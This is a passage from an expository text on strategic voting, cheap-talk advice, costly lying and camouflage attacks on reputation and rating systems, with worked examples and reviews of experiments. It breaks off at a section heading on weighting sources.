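| Seven of twelve, all vote their signals | 0.4% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 80% |
| One juror alone | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, used a model of this kind to show that unanimity can produce high rates of both errors, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. In the example, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant is 7.9% with three jurors, 11.9% with six and 13.9% with twelve, and it approaches 15.7% as the jury grows. Twelve strategic jurors do worse than one would alone, a possibility *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* (2022) also points out.

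The problem with unanimity is the rule, not the jurors. Twelve honest jurors would acquit almost everyone under it, and strategic voting raises the share of right verdicts from 53.4% to 74.5%. If conviction needs only seven votes, honest voting is an equilibrium. A juror is then pivotal when six of the other eleven vote guilty. If her own signal is innocent, the twelve signals split evenly and she has no reason to vote against her signal. If her signal is guilty, the odds on guilt are 16 to 1, so she votes guilty. More generally, if a rule already makes the best possible use of honest votes, no juror who shares the common goal can gain by voting dishonestly, since a gain for one would be a gain for all.

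The last column is the accuracy p(D) from the argument against fixed accuracies. Here it drops from 80% to 55.7%, although no juror is malicious. A single accuracy figure also doesn't capture how informative the votes are, because under unanimity an innocent vote still divides the odds on guilt by four, while a guilty vote multiplies them by only 1.13. After twelve guilty votes, there is still an 18% chance that the defendant is innocent.

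A conviction threshold of one half is low for a criminal court. If jurors require a 90% probability of guilt, the jury is much more careful, and under the unanimity rule it convicts 0.7% of innocent defendants and 35% of guilty ones. Requiring only seven votes out of twelve still convicts fewer innocent defendants and more guilty ones, and honest voting is still an equilibrium under that rule.

Voters can also have reason to vote against their signals under majority rule. *Informed Collective Decision Making via Voting* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which voters decide on a stricter pandemic policy, and each receives a "high risk" signal with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low. Suppose ten others vote their signals and split five to five, which is far more likely when the risk is low. With even starting odds, a voter who holds a "high risk" signal and takes the tie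 into account should conclude that the risk is low, at odds of about 60 to 1, and vote against her signal.

### Deliberation, mistrials and experiments

Real juries differ from this model in several ways, some of them important. For example, the model allows only two signals, so no juror can hold evidence that outweighs eleven guilty votes. A real juror who had noticed a sound alibi would vote innocent whatever she inferred from the others. Martinelli (1998) lets jurors perceive a full range of signals and identifies a condition under which unanimity leans towards convicting the innocent, so the bias depends on the evidence jurors can receive.

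Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, adds two other missing features, mistrials and communication. For each, he finds conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and the unanimity rule then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

To see how mistrials help, suppose that acquittal also requires twelve votes and that any disagreement leads to a new trial. A juror is now pivotal when the other eleven all vote guilty or all vote innocent. If the others vote their signals and her own is innocent, they are four times as likely to all vote innocent as to all vote guilty. If an unnecessary mistrial is equally bad in both cases, she should vote innocent. But with the figures in the example, twelve independent signals agree only about 7% of the time, so a court would need about fifteen trials for each verdict.

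If the jurors first hold a show of hands and everyone reports honestly, they all learn how many of the twelve signals point to guilt. Since they want the same thing, they then vote the same way, and the verdict is right 98.8% of the time under unanimity or any other rule. Han reports a similar result by Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv, who showed that different voting rules lead to the same equilibrium outcomes once voters can deliberate.

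Even a modest difference in jurors' standards of proof can give them a reason to misreport their signals in a show of hands. Suppose eleven jurors would convict at a 90% probability of guilt and the twelfth insists on 99%. Seven guilty signals give a probability of 94%, and eight give 99.6%, so under unanimity and honest reports the jury convicts only with at least eight. Now suppose one of the eleven holds an innocent signal. If the others report honestly, his report changes the verdict only when exactly seven of them report guilt. The probability of guilt is then 94%, which is enough for him but not for the twelfth juror, so he reports guilt. One juror's power to block a conviction thus gives the others a motive to mislead him. This fits Feddersen's remark to Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

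Laboratory experiments can test whether people reason pivotally. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) had groups of three or six make a jury-like decision under majority rule and under unanimity, with and without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The group decisions fitted the theory less well.

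Such a gap is to be expected, because the probability of a unanimous guilty verdict is the product of each juror's probability of voting guilty. If jurors with innocent signals in the twelve-person example voted guilty 70% of the time instead of 81%, the jury would convict 3.7% of innocent defendants instead of 13.9%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people change their votes with the rule than it is for any particular rate of wrongful conviction.

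Unlike jurors, subjects in the standard experiments know exactly how reliable their signals are. Li and Suzuki (2015) withheld that information in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* and compared voting under majority and unanimity rules. Their subjects still appeared to vote strategically.

### Less accurate votes and a better decision

In larger groups, voters often disagree about more than the facts. Han's dissertation divides them into those who always want a policy accepted, those who always want it rejected, and those whose preference depends on the facts. He defines the informed majority decision as the outcome that would win under the same vote threshold if everyone knew the facts.

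In one of his examples, the stricter pandemic policy needs 60% of the votes. 20% of voters always accept it, 30% always reject it, and the other 50% want it only if the risk is high. These undecided voters receive a "high risk" signal with probability 0.75 when the risk is high and 0.2 when it is low. If they all vote according to their signals, the policy gets 20% + 37.5% = 57.5% of the votes when the risk is high, so in a large electorate it will almost certainly fail even though a majority would want it.

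Suppose undecided voters accept 96% of the time after a "high risk" signal and 48% of the time after a "low risk" one. Support is then 62% when the risk is high and 48.8% when it is low, so a large electorate almost always reaches the informed majority decision. With Han's prior probability of 0.4 for high risk, the share of undecided voters who vote for the option they would want if they knew the fact drops from 78% to 59%, even though the decision improves. A rule-maker who took this drop for incompetence and gave these voters less weight would be punishing them for correcting a bias in the rule.

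Han proves a more general result for groups like this one. As the electorate grows, the probability that a set of strategies produces the informed majority decision approaches 1 if and only if the most that any group of voters could gain by changing strategies together shrinks to zero. Such strategies always exist. The theorem assumes that voters with fixed preferences vote accordingly and that neither camp can decide the outcome alone. It does not cover unanimity, under which a single voter can block acceptance.

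This is good news for strategic voting, but much of it depends on allowing groups to change strategy together. One undecided voter in a large electorate can do almost nothing about a result of 57.5%, but half the electorate can change it if its members know the signal probabilities and the sizes of the camps and can agree on figures like 96% and 48%. Han's second mechanism, which adds a poll that doesn't count before the vote, requires less of voters. Every equilibrium of the kind he considers still reaches the informed majority decision. In one simple equilibrium, voters report their signals in the poll and then vote for what they prefer in light of the result. In his simulations, agents run by large language models followed that strategy without an explicit hint.

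### An adviser with a known bias

The strategic jurors sometimes voted against what they had seen, but an adviser whose aims differ slightly from the decision-maker's can be strategic without saying anything false. The standard model of such advice comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission*. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because the adviser loses nothing by sending a message and nobody can verify it.

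For example, an app store might consult a security analyst about how tightly to restrict an app. The app's danger x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only the analyst knows it. The store chooses a level of restriction a, also between 0 and 1, and wants it to match the danger, so its loss is (a − x)². The analyst prefers slightly tighter restrictions than the store does, so his loss is (a − x − b)², with b = 1/20. Both sides know b.

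If the store took his reports at face value, he would report x + 1/20. If it subtracted 1/20 to correct for this, he would add another 1/20. He can't report x precisely in equilibrium, because he would always want to exaggerate a little. But he can give a vaguer report that says only which of several intervals contains x. The store's best response is then to choose the midpoint of the interval he names, so he can change its decision only by naming a different interval, which moves the decision by a lot.

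Call the cuts between intervals t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. When x lies exactly on the cut tᵢ, the analyst must be indifferent between the intervals on either side, so his ideal restriction, tᵢ + b, must lie halfway between their midpoints:

tᵢ + b = ½[(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b,

which makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, here 1/5. With N intervals and a first interval of length w, the lengths add up to Nw + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since w must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) has to be less than 1, or N(N − 1) less than 10. That allows three intervals but not four. With three, w = 2/15, and the cuts fall at 2/15 and 7/15.

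| The analyst says that x lies | The store chooses |
|---|---|
| below 2/15 | 1/15 |
| between 2/15 and 7/15 | 3/10 |
| above 7/15 | 11/15 |

There are also less informative equilibria, with two intervals or with reports from the analyst that convey nothing. A smaller bias allows finer reports, and with a bias of 1/4 or more he can convey nothing. The intervals widen towards the top because he is tempted to exaggerate the danger, so a claim that an app is very dangerous can convey only rough information.

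All of his reports are true, so anyone who checked them against the facts would put his accuracy at 1, and the log-odds formula would give him infinite weight. Yet with his advice the store's typical error (the root mean square) is still 0.126, compared with 0.289 with no advice and zero if it knew x. An error rate misses this loss because it measures only how often a source says something false, and his reports are true but vague.

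How vague his report is depends on which actions the store can take. Suppose it can only allow an app (a = 0) or block it (a = 1). The store would like to block when x is above 1/2, and he would like it to block when x is above 9/20. In the informative equilibrium, he recommends blocking from 9/20 upwards and the store complies. His advice now has one cutoff instead of two, and it leads the store to block apps it would rather allow in the 5% of cases where x is between 9/20 and 1/2.

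If the store could commit to following the adviser's report exactly, he would report x + 1/20, capped at 1. The store's typical error would then be at most 0.05, compared with 0.126 when it interprets his report allowing for his bias, and both sides would be better off. But the arrangement lasts only as long as the store doesn't subtract the 1/20 it knows he has added. All of this assumes that the store knows his bias. If it has to infer his motives from repeated advice, his reports also affect what it will believe next time.

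### Voters who want opposite things

A single source that is certainly hostile is worthless as evidence, but a group with opposed members is harder to judge. Jaehoon Kim and Mark Fey studied this case in 2007, using the term "adversarial preferences" for voters who agree completely about the facts but want opposite decisions. For example, some shareholders voting on a merger may own more of a competitor than of the company itself, so they would like the merger to go through if it is bad for the company.

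Suppose 60% of a large body of shareholders want good mergers accepted and bad ones rejected, while 40% want the reverse. Good and bad mergers are equally likely, each shareholder's signal is right 80% of the time, and a simple majority decides. If the larger group votes its signals and the smaller group votes against its own, a good merger gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the votes and a bad one gets 44%, so good mergers are accepted and bad ones rejected, as the larger group wants.

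The smaller group can do better by ignoring its signals and always voting to accept. A bad merger then gets 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 52% of the vote and goes through. This group's votes are now right half the time, up from 20%, but they do far more damage.

The larger group's members can respond by accepting only half the time after a good signal and never after a bad one. A good merger then gets 64% of the vote and a bad one 46%. But the smaller group can then switch to always rejecting, so good mergers get only 24% and fail. Each side's best plan depends on the other's, and in this sequence neither side settles on one.

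Han confirms that when two opposed groups are of similar size, there may be no equilibrium that withstands deviations by coalitions of any size. If only limited numbers of voters can coordinate, he finds that voting can still reach the informed majority decision, and he shows how this depends on the relative sizes of the two groups and the largest coalition that can form. For someone designing a vote, how well the opponents can organise matters as much as how many there are.

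### Opposed advisers who pay to lie

Lying often has drawbacks for the liar, such as the effort of fabricating evidence or damage to a reputation. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies two perfectly informed senders with opposed interests who can misreport but incur a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Vaccari notes that without any penalty for lying, such senders could convey no information.

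In one example, a regulator must approve or reject a drug whose net benefit θ can be any number, and it wants to approve if θ is at least zero. The manufacturer always wants approval and a competitor always wants rejection. Each gains 1 from its preferred decision and loses d if its report differs from the truth by d. θ is distributed symmetrically around zero, so the regulator has no reason to favour either side. In the equilibrium that Vaccari singles out, the regulator follows whichever of two conflicting reports is further from zero.

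If θ is 1/2 or more, the competitor tells the truth, because a lie large enough to win would cost at least as much as it could gain. When θ is closer to zero, both sides randomize between telling the truth and lying. At θ = 1/4, each tells the truth with probability one half. When the manufacturer lies, it picks a value uniformly at random between 1/4 and 3/4, and when the competitor lies, it picks one between −3/4 and −1/4.

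The manufacturer must tell the truth exactly half the time to make the competitor indifferent between honesty and its smallest useful lie, a report just below −1/4. That lie costs the competitor 1/2 and works only if the manufacturer has told the truth. The same reasoning at other values of θ gives a truth-telling probability of 2|θ| for |θ| below 1/2.

When θ = 1/4, the regulator makes the wrong decision 37.5% of the time. It learns the truth whenever the competitor is honest, since both reports are then positive. When the competitor lies, the lie succeeds three times in four. In general, the error rate is (1 − 4θ²)/2, so the regulator errs most often when θ is near zero. If the regulator's stake grows with the size of θ, mistakes usually matter least in these cases.

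A track record would hide this pattern. Suppose half the past cases lay above 1/2 or below −1/2 and the rest were spread evenly in between. Each sender would have told the truth in 75% of cases, always in the clear ones and almost never in the closest. That figure would overstate a sender's honesty in the close cases, where the regulator most needs its help. How a sender lies also depends on its opponent. If the cost of a lie rises increasingly steeply with its size, senders who lie are more likely to tell large lies than small ones, because each has to keep the other indifferent.

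Another equilibrium of the same game leads to the right decision every time. The regulator puts the whole burden of proof on the manufacturer and approves the drug only if the manufacturer claims a benefit of at least 1. If θ is between 0 and 1, the manufacturer claims 1, because it gains at least as much from approval as it loses by exaggerating. If the drug is harmful, the manufacturer would lose more by making that claim than it would gain from approval, so it reports the truth. The competitor has no influence on the decision, so it also tells the truth. At θ = 1/4, the manufacturer never tells the truth under this rule and the competitor always does, whereas each told the truth half the time under the other rule.

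Vaccari rejects this equilibrium because it requires the regulator to reject the drug when both senders report 1/4, even though the competitor is known to be truthful and has just admitted that the drug is beneficial. A regulator that decides afresh after reading the reports would approve the drug, and once the manufacturer expects that, it stops exaggerating. With three or more senders, it can also be an equilibrium for all of them to be honest, since a lone liar's report would conflict with the others, but senders on the same side can then agree to lie together.

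His objection applies when the decision-maker is free to reconsider. If an agency could publish its standard of proof and keep to it, even when the reports plainly favoured approval, it could make the right decision every time by relying on just one interested party.

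## Telling the truth now in order to deceive later

The drug regulator in Vaccari's model hears from each sender once. When a source reports repeatedly, each report also affects how much the decision-maker will trust the next one. A malicious source can exploit this by telling the truth until a lie is worth more. Researchers call this camouflage.

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a decision-maker who doesn't know whether the person advising her is a friend or an enemy and can learn this only from what they do. People become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend for a while. Sobel describes when an enemy gains by using that reputation to deceive her. Until then she benefits from true reports, and the theory explains how long-term relationships can work without a binding contract.

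### A small decision followed by a large one

An example with two decisions is enough to show when a malicious source gains by telling the truth first. Suppose an app store consults a reviewer about two apps, one after the other. Each app is as likely to be malware as clean, and the store has no other information. The reviewer knows which it is. With probability 0.6 he is honest and reports the truth. Otherwise he is malicious and may lie. The store learns after each decision whether the report was true, so a lie reveals that he is malicious. The store loses s₁ if it decides wrongly about the first app and s₂ if it decides wrongly about the second, and a malicious reviewer gains whatever the store loses.

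The store follows the first report, since it is right at least 60% of the time. A malicious reviewer can then do one of two things:

- If he lies about the first app, he gains s₁. The store then ignores his second report and guesses, which gains him s₂/2 on average.
- If he tells the truth about the first app, he gains nothing yet. The store still trusts him, so he lies about the second app and gains s₂.

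The source does better by telling the truth first if s₂ > s₁ + s₂/2, that is, if the second stake is more than twice the first.

When the stakes are 1 for the first app and 5 for the second, a malicious reviewer gains 5 by waiting and 3.5 by lying at once, so every malicious reviewer tells the truth about the first app. Honest reviewers do too, so the probability that a reviewer is honest stays at 0.6 after a correct first report. When both stakes are 1, every malicious reviewer lies at once, so a reviewer whose first report is correct must be honest. The store therefore can't judge how strongly a correct report indicates honesty without knowing what the reviewer would have gained by lying.

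The factor of two depends on what the store does after it exposes a liar. Suppose the reviewer is honest with probability 0.95 and the store has a backup source that is right 90% of the time. Once exposed, a malicious reviewer can expect to gain only s₂/10 from the store's later mistakes, so he waits whenever s₂ is more than about 1.11 times s₁. Camouflage is more attractive when the store has good alternatives, because he loses more by being caught early.

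When the store distrusts a reviewer, it can't be an equilibrium for all malicious reviewers to tell the truth first. If the reviewer is honest with probability 0.4 and they all did so, a correct first report would leave that probability unchanged, and the store would ignore the second report. With stakes of 1 and 5, there is an equilibrium in which two-thirds of malicious reviewers tell the truth first. A correct report then raises the probability of honesty from 0.4 to 0.5, and the store follows the next report 70% of the time and does the opposite 30% of the time. Its expected loss is 2.7, compared with 3 if it guessed both times. A single report from such a source was worthless, but the store gains here because most malicious reviewers tell the truth about the first app.

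### Choosing the stakes

The store may be able to choose which apps to show a new reviewer first. The table gives the store's expected loss when the reviewer is honest with probability 0.6 and the two stakes add up to 6.

| First stake | Second stake | A malicious reviewer's first report | Store's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | lie | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | lie | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | either | 1.6 |
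| 1 | 5 | truth | 2.0 |

The store does best to make the first stake smaller than the second, but not too small. With stakes of 2 and 4, a malicious reviewer gains the same whether he lies now or later. If the first stake were smaller, he would give up less by telling the truth to keep the store's trust. With more than two decisions, the same calculation gives stakes that double each time, and the expected loss falls towards 1.2. It can't fall below that, because the store would still have to guess even if it exposed every malicious reviewer at the start.

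*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds a similar pattern in a game where the adviser's aims are known and the person receiving the advice may be hiding a bias. A biased investor, for example, might follow her adviser's preferred plan for a while so that he keeps giving her accurate information. If the possible bias is large and her initial reputation is poor, the best equilibrium for both sides has stakes that rise over time, and in every period the biased investor is indifferent between revealing her bias and waiting. When the possible bias is larger, the stakes start smaller and grow faster. Both sides also prefer to spread the total stakes over as many periods as possible.

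### What twenty correct reports show

Now suppose the reviewer reports on twenty minor apps before an important one, and all twenty reports turn out to be correct. A decision-maker who uses the accuracy model might estimate his accuracy with Laplace's rule of succession. If every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the expected accuracy after s correct reports out of n is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

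After twenty correct reports, the reviewer's estimated accuracy is 21/22, or about 95%. The reviewer's log-odds weight is ln 21 = 3.04, which is more than the combined weight of the scanner, the analyst and the ordinary user from the earlier example (2.64).

But if the last app matters more than 21 times as much as each of the others, every malicious reviewer does best to tell the truth twenty times and then lie. After those twenty reports, the probability that the reviewer is honest is still 0.6, and so is the probability that the last report is correct. The right weight for that report is 0.405, less than a third of the scanner's. The decision-maker expects it to be wrong about one time in twenty, but it will be wrong two times in five.

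To judge the record properly, she needs to ask how likely a malicious reviewer was to produce it. Write h for the honesty probability at the start and τ for the probability that a malicious reviewer would have told the truth all twenty times. After twenty correct reports,

odds that the reviewer is honest = h/(1 − h) × 1/τ.

If malicious reviewers would have lied about half of the apps at random, τ is about one in a million, and the record is almost conclusive evidence of honesty. If they would all have lied only about the important app, τ is 1, and the record is no evidence at all. Laplace's rule works for the scanner, whose errors don't depend on what is at stake. It doesn't work for reviewers because it leaves out τ, which can't be estimated from correct reports, however many there are.

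### Honest mistakes give lies cover

In the two-app example, honest reviewers never make mistakes, so a single lie exposes a malicious one. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to sources whose information is imperfect, such as insiders and market gurus whose announcements move asset prices. When a prediction fails, the public can't be sure whether the speaker lied or made an honest mistake, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Benabou and Laroque conclude that markets may need restrictions on insider trading when truthfulness is hard to verify.

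Suppose honest reviewers are right 90% of the time. Malicious reviewers see the same imperfect evidence but a quarter of the time report the opposite of what it suggests, so they are right 70% of the time. If a reviewer initially has a 60% chance of being honest, one wrong report lowers that to about 33%. Five correct reports are then enough to bring it back above 60%.

The store could dismiss every reviewer at the first mistake, but an honest one would have only a 12% chance of surviving twenty reports. It could also wait for a longer record. After fourteen correct reports and six wrong ones, a typical result for the malicious reviewer, the probability that the reviewer is honest is about 6%. So a malicious reviewer who wants to keep the store's trust has to lie less often, and would do best to save his lies for the apps that matter most. The store could then estimate his error rate accurately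 and still know little about how much damage he does.

### The double agent Garbo

Juan Pujol García used camouflage on a large scale during the Second World War. He was a double agent for MI5, the British security service, under the code name Garbo, and German intelligence believed he was its spy in Britain. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of agents and sent the Germans a mixture of fiction, harmless facts, and valuable facts that arrived too late. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, he wrote a letter that correctly reported the departure of a convoy. It was postmarked before the landings, but the British held it back until the Germans could no longer use it. The Germans regretted the delay and praised his work.

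In the early hours of 6 June 1944, Garbo warned the Germans by radio that the invasion was under way, again too late to help them. Three days later he told them that the Normandy landings were a diversion and the main attack would come near Calais. German commanders kept large forces around Calais for weeks. His message was part of a wider deception that included dummy equipment and false radio traffic, so nobody can say exactly how much it contributed. The Germans went on trusting him and awarded him the Iron Cross.

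Garbo's late reports did the Allies almost no harm. In the terms of the two-app example, a true report that comes too late has a first stake near zero, so a deceiver gains by telling the truth first for almost any second stake. A decision-maker who only counts correct reports would give such a report full credit, but it would deserve very little under Sobel's condition that the information be valuable as well as accurate.

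### Attacks on rating systems

Computer scientists study the same problem in online marketplaces and other systems where buyers rely on ratings from people they don't know. They distinguish several kinds of attack:

- In a constant attack, the source follows the same plan throughout. It may always praise certain sellers, always criticise them, or always report the opposite of what it saw.
- In a camouflage attack, it rates honestly until people trust it and then begins to lie.
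- In whitewashing, it abandons an account with a bad record and opens a new one.
- In a Sybil attack, one party controls several accounts and presents them as separate sources.

Whitewashing, or returning under a new name, can make camouflage unnecessary. If the store again assumes that the malicious reviewer is honest with probability 0.6, he can lie about both apps and gain 6 instead of 5. The store can respond by giving new accounts little weight, but this also penalises honest newcomers. Sybil accounts can do damage without any record, because four new accounts with a weight of 0.405 each have a combined weight of 1.62, enough to outvote the scanner.

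In *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015) compared how well several programs cope with constant attacks. In their simulations, a seller completes each transaction successfully with an unknown probability. An adviser who has seen n transactions reports how many succeeded, and a buyer's program uses the report to estimate the seller's reliability. The three existing programs they tested were TRAVOS, which judges an adviser by how reliable its earlier recommendations were; BLADE, which learns how an adviser's ratings relate to the facts and can use reversed ratings; and MET, which uses an evolutionary algorithm designed to resist several typical attacks. Their own method, ITC, assumes that dishonest advisers behave in the way that makes their reports least informative.

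They scored each program with a measure that penalises it for giving a low probability to what turned out to be true. When the attackers used the worst strategy, ITC scored better than the other three unless there were so few honest advisers that the reports contained no information. This is unsurprising, since ITC was given both the strategy and the probability that an adviser was honest. In a harder test, they mixed ninety random strategies with the worst one in varying proportions, and ITC still came closer to the truth than the other programs. It also did better than TRAVOS and MET when it had to use their estimates of the adviser's honesty. TRAVOS and MET were often overconfident, giving too little probability to unlikely outcomes. The simulations did not include camouflage, whitewashing or Sybil attacks.

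### How much a dishonest report gives away

The measure behind this work is information leakage. The uncertainty about a fact X, in bits, is its entropy,

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

which is 1 for a fair coin toss. If H(X | R) is the average uncertainty that remains after report R, the information leakage is

H(X) − H(X | R).

On this measure, an attack is more harmful the less information its reports leak about whether an app is malware. When malware and clean apps are equally likely, a report that is always right leaks one bit, one that is right 80% of the time leaks 0.28 bits, and one that is right half the time leaks nothing. A report that is always wrong also leaks one bit, because a user can reverse it.

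The worst constant attack therefore often includes some truth. With two options and an honesty probability p of at most one half, the attacker should tell the truth with probability

(1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p).

For p = 0.4 this is one sixth, the same rate that made a single report worthless in the earlier example. If p is above one half, the attacker leaks the least information by always lying.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of occasional truth using a game with three cards, an ace, a king and a queen. Alice holds the king and asks Bob what he has. If Bob always lies, then when he says "queen" she knows he has the ace.

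Dishonest advisers find it harder to hide the truth when there are more possible reports. An adviser who has seen five transactions can report any of six numbers of successes. The worst attackers choose evenly among the five false numbers, so the true one still stands out as long as more than one adviser in six is honest. This result assumes that attackers don't coordinate. If they could agree on a single false number, it would stand out more than the true one.

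### Why camouflage can be a weak attack

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, applied the same measure to sources that change their behaviour over time. They found that camouflage is far from the most harmful attack. How much an attack leaks depends on what the user can learn about past reports, and they distinguish three kinds of user:

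- A blind user never finds out whether past reports were true.
- An aware user always finds out.
- A general user forms an opinion about each past report, and this opinion is right with probability q.

A blind user has no record by which to judge the source, so an attacker gains nothing by building a good one. Telling the truth first only gives the user useful information. The most damaging strategy is therefore to repeat the worst constant attack in every round.

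Telling the truth first builds trust with an aware user, but if every source does it, the first report gives the user a full bit. Suppose a source makes two reports and is honest with probability 0.6. An honest source tells the truth both times. The most damaging attacker chooses with equal probability among truth then lie, lie then truth, and two lies, so it tells the truth first only a third of the time. The two reports together then leak 0.40 bits, compared with 1.03 bits under pure camouflage, where the attacker always tells the truth first and then lies. Always lying twice also leaks 1.03 bits, because the aware user recognises the liar after the first report and reverses the second.

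In longer sequences, the attacker should begin by telling the truth slightly less than half the time, with probability 15/31 for the first of five reports. As long as it keeps telling the truth, this probability should fall with each report, reaching zero for the last. Once it has lied, it should report at random, since the user now knows it is an attacker. An attacker can make all n reports worthless to an aware user only if the honesty probability is at most 1/2ⁿ, which is 1/32 for five reports. Against a blind user, it can do so if the honesty probability is at most one half.

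For general users, Wang and colleagues calculated the worst attacks numerically for two and five reports. When the user's hindsight is poor and honest sources are common, the attacker should lie from the start. When hindsight is good, the attacker should sometimes tell the truth first, but the best probability of doing so was never above one half in the cases they calculated. Any hindsight also makes it much harder for the attacker to hide everything. With two reports, the attacker can hide everything only if the honesty probability is at most one quarter, whether the user's opinions are right 60% or 100% of the time.

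This seems to contradict the two-app example, in which every malicious reviewer tells the truth first. The two analyses measure harm differently. Information leakage weights every report equally, but the malicious reviewer cares about wrong decisions and how much harm each one does. The table compares three plans the reviewer could use against a user who knows how malicious sources behave, again with an honesty probability of 0.6.

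| Malicious source's plan | Information leaked (bits out of 2) | Source's gain, stakes 1 and 1 | Source's gain, stakes 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, then lie | 1.03 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Lie, then report at random | 0.63 | 1.50 | 3.5 |
| Any sequence with a lie, equally often | 0.40 | 1.33 | 4.0 |

When the stakes are equal, pure camouflage is the weakest of the three plans by both measures. When the stakes are 1 and 5, it leaks the most information but still does the most damage, because nearly all of that information is about the lower-stakes app. Someone defending a rating system in which every rating counts about the same should worry less about camouflage than the literature on these attacks suggests, but an intelligence service that relies on one spy's report about an invasion has much more reason to worry.

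The leakage measure also assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from the attacker's strategy. A user who applies Laplace's rule after twenty correct reports does not do this, so camouflage harms her more than it would harm the ideal user. The danger of camouflage in practice depends partly on how people interpret a clean record.

### Do people see through camouflage?

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested this in a twenty-round game. In each round, a sender reports on a fact, and the receiver states how likely she thinks it is and then learns whether the sender lied. Benevolent senders always tell the truth, and malevolent ones want the receiver to be wrong. The fifth round counts several times as much as any other, so a malevolent sender has a good reason to tell the truth four times and then lie.

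Malevolent senders told the truth for four rounds and then lied in the fifth about a quarter of the time, and this tactic earned more on average than their other tactics. Most receivers showed no special caution in the fifth round if the sender had not lied before. In one version of the game, only 20% of senders were benevolent. If a quarter of the 80% who were malevolent used the tactic, they also made up 20% of all senders. Among senders with four true reports, there were then at least as many malevolent as benevolent ones, so a receiver should have been no more confident in the fifth report than in a coin toss.

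In the standard equilibrium, fully rational players would not behave like this. Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results with a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely. A receiver who reasons this way may know how often malevolent senders lie on average without considering when they lie. Four true reports then seem much stronger evidence of honesty than they are. Someone who uses Laplace's rule to judge a report about an important app from twenty reports about minor apps makes the same mistake.

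People can also become suspicious of a source for being too consistent. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, studied this in an online experiment with 262 participants at Waseda University in Japan. A virtual pot is either blue, with three blue balls and two red, or red, with the numbers reversed. In each round, an adviser draws three balls, putting each back, and recommends a colour to a guesser, who then guesses the pot's colour. The pot stays the same for ten or twenty rounds, and the guesser learns its colour only at the end, so she has to judge the adviser by the pattern of recommendations rather than by their accuracy.

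The adviser is either unbiased and wants the guess to be right, or biased and wants the guesser to choose one particular colour. In the main conditions, the probability that the adviser was unbiased was 50% or 80%. Because the guesser had no information of her own, in theory she should always follow the recommendation, however suspicious she is. At 50%, for example, an unbiased adviser's first recommendation is right 64.8% of the time if it follows the majority of the three balls, and a biased adviser's is right half the time, so following the first recommendation is right 57.4% of the time.

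Participants followed human advisers only about 75% of the time in these conditions. They were less likely to comply when the adviser had just changed the recommendation, and the longer the adviser had repeated the same one. Both effects were statistically significant, with coefficients of −0.846 for a change (standard error 0.387) and −0.245 for each further repetition (standard error 0.092). If these are on the log-odds scale, as is usual for such a model, a change cuts the odds of compliance by 57% and each further repetition cuts them by 22%.

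Kamijo and colleagues interpret this as a dilemma for experts, because people take repeated advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign that the expert doesn't know much. Another condition supports the link between repetition and suspected bias. When participants knew that the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer reduced compliance, but changes still did. Yet participants thought that advisers who changed their recommendations more often were more likely to be unbiased. So they seem to have separated the probability that an adviser is honest from the probability that a report is correct.

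A biased adviser could therefore try to appear honest by occasionally recommending the other colour. Biased human advisers changed their recommendation 2.88 times on average in the first ten rounds, although in the theoretical equilibrium they never change it. Biased computer advisers, which followed a fixed rule with a 10% error rate, changed theirs 2.11 times. The difference was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the human advisers changed their recommendations to appear honest.

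Guessers followed computer advisers somewhat more often than human ones, by about 6 percentage points overall (standard error 3.5) and, more clearly, by about 15 points when the advisers were biased (standard error 6.7). Kamijo and colleagues suggest that automated advice could reduce the problem because people don't suspect a program of hidden motives, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants knew exactly how the programs worked, including how often they made errors, which is rarely true of automated advice elsewhere. The games with possibly biased computer advisers also lasted twenty rounds, twice as long as those with possibly biased human ones.

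In two further conditions, the guesser drew one ball herself in each round. In theory, such private information could worsen communication and leave the guesser worse off. The experiment found no sign of this, as participants guessed correctly about as often as without it. They were also less likely to follow wrong recommendations, and whether a recommendation matched their own draws so far influenced them much more than whether the adviser had changed or repeated it.

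## Weighting sources by their track record when one is an opponent

The receivers in these experiments judged each sender's record by intuition. A decision-maker can instead use a formula that lowers a source's weight every time the source makes a mistake. She then doesn't need to estimate the sources' accuracy in advance or guess their motives. But a malicious source can track how its weight changes and use that to decide when to lie.

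### Halving a weight after each error

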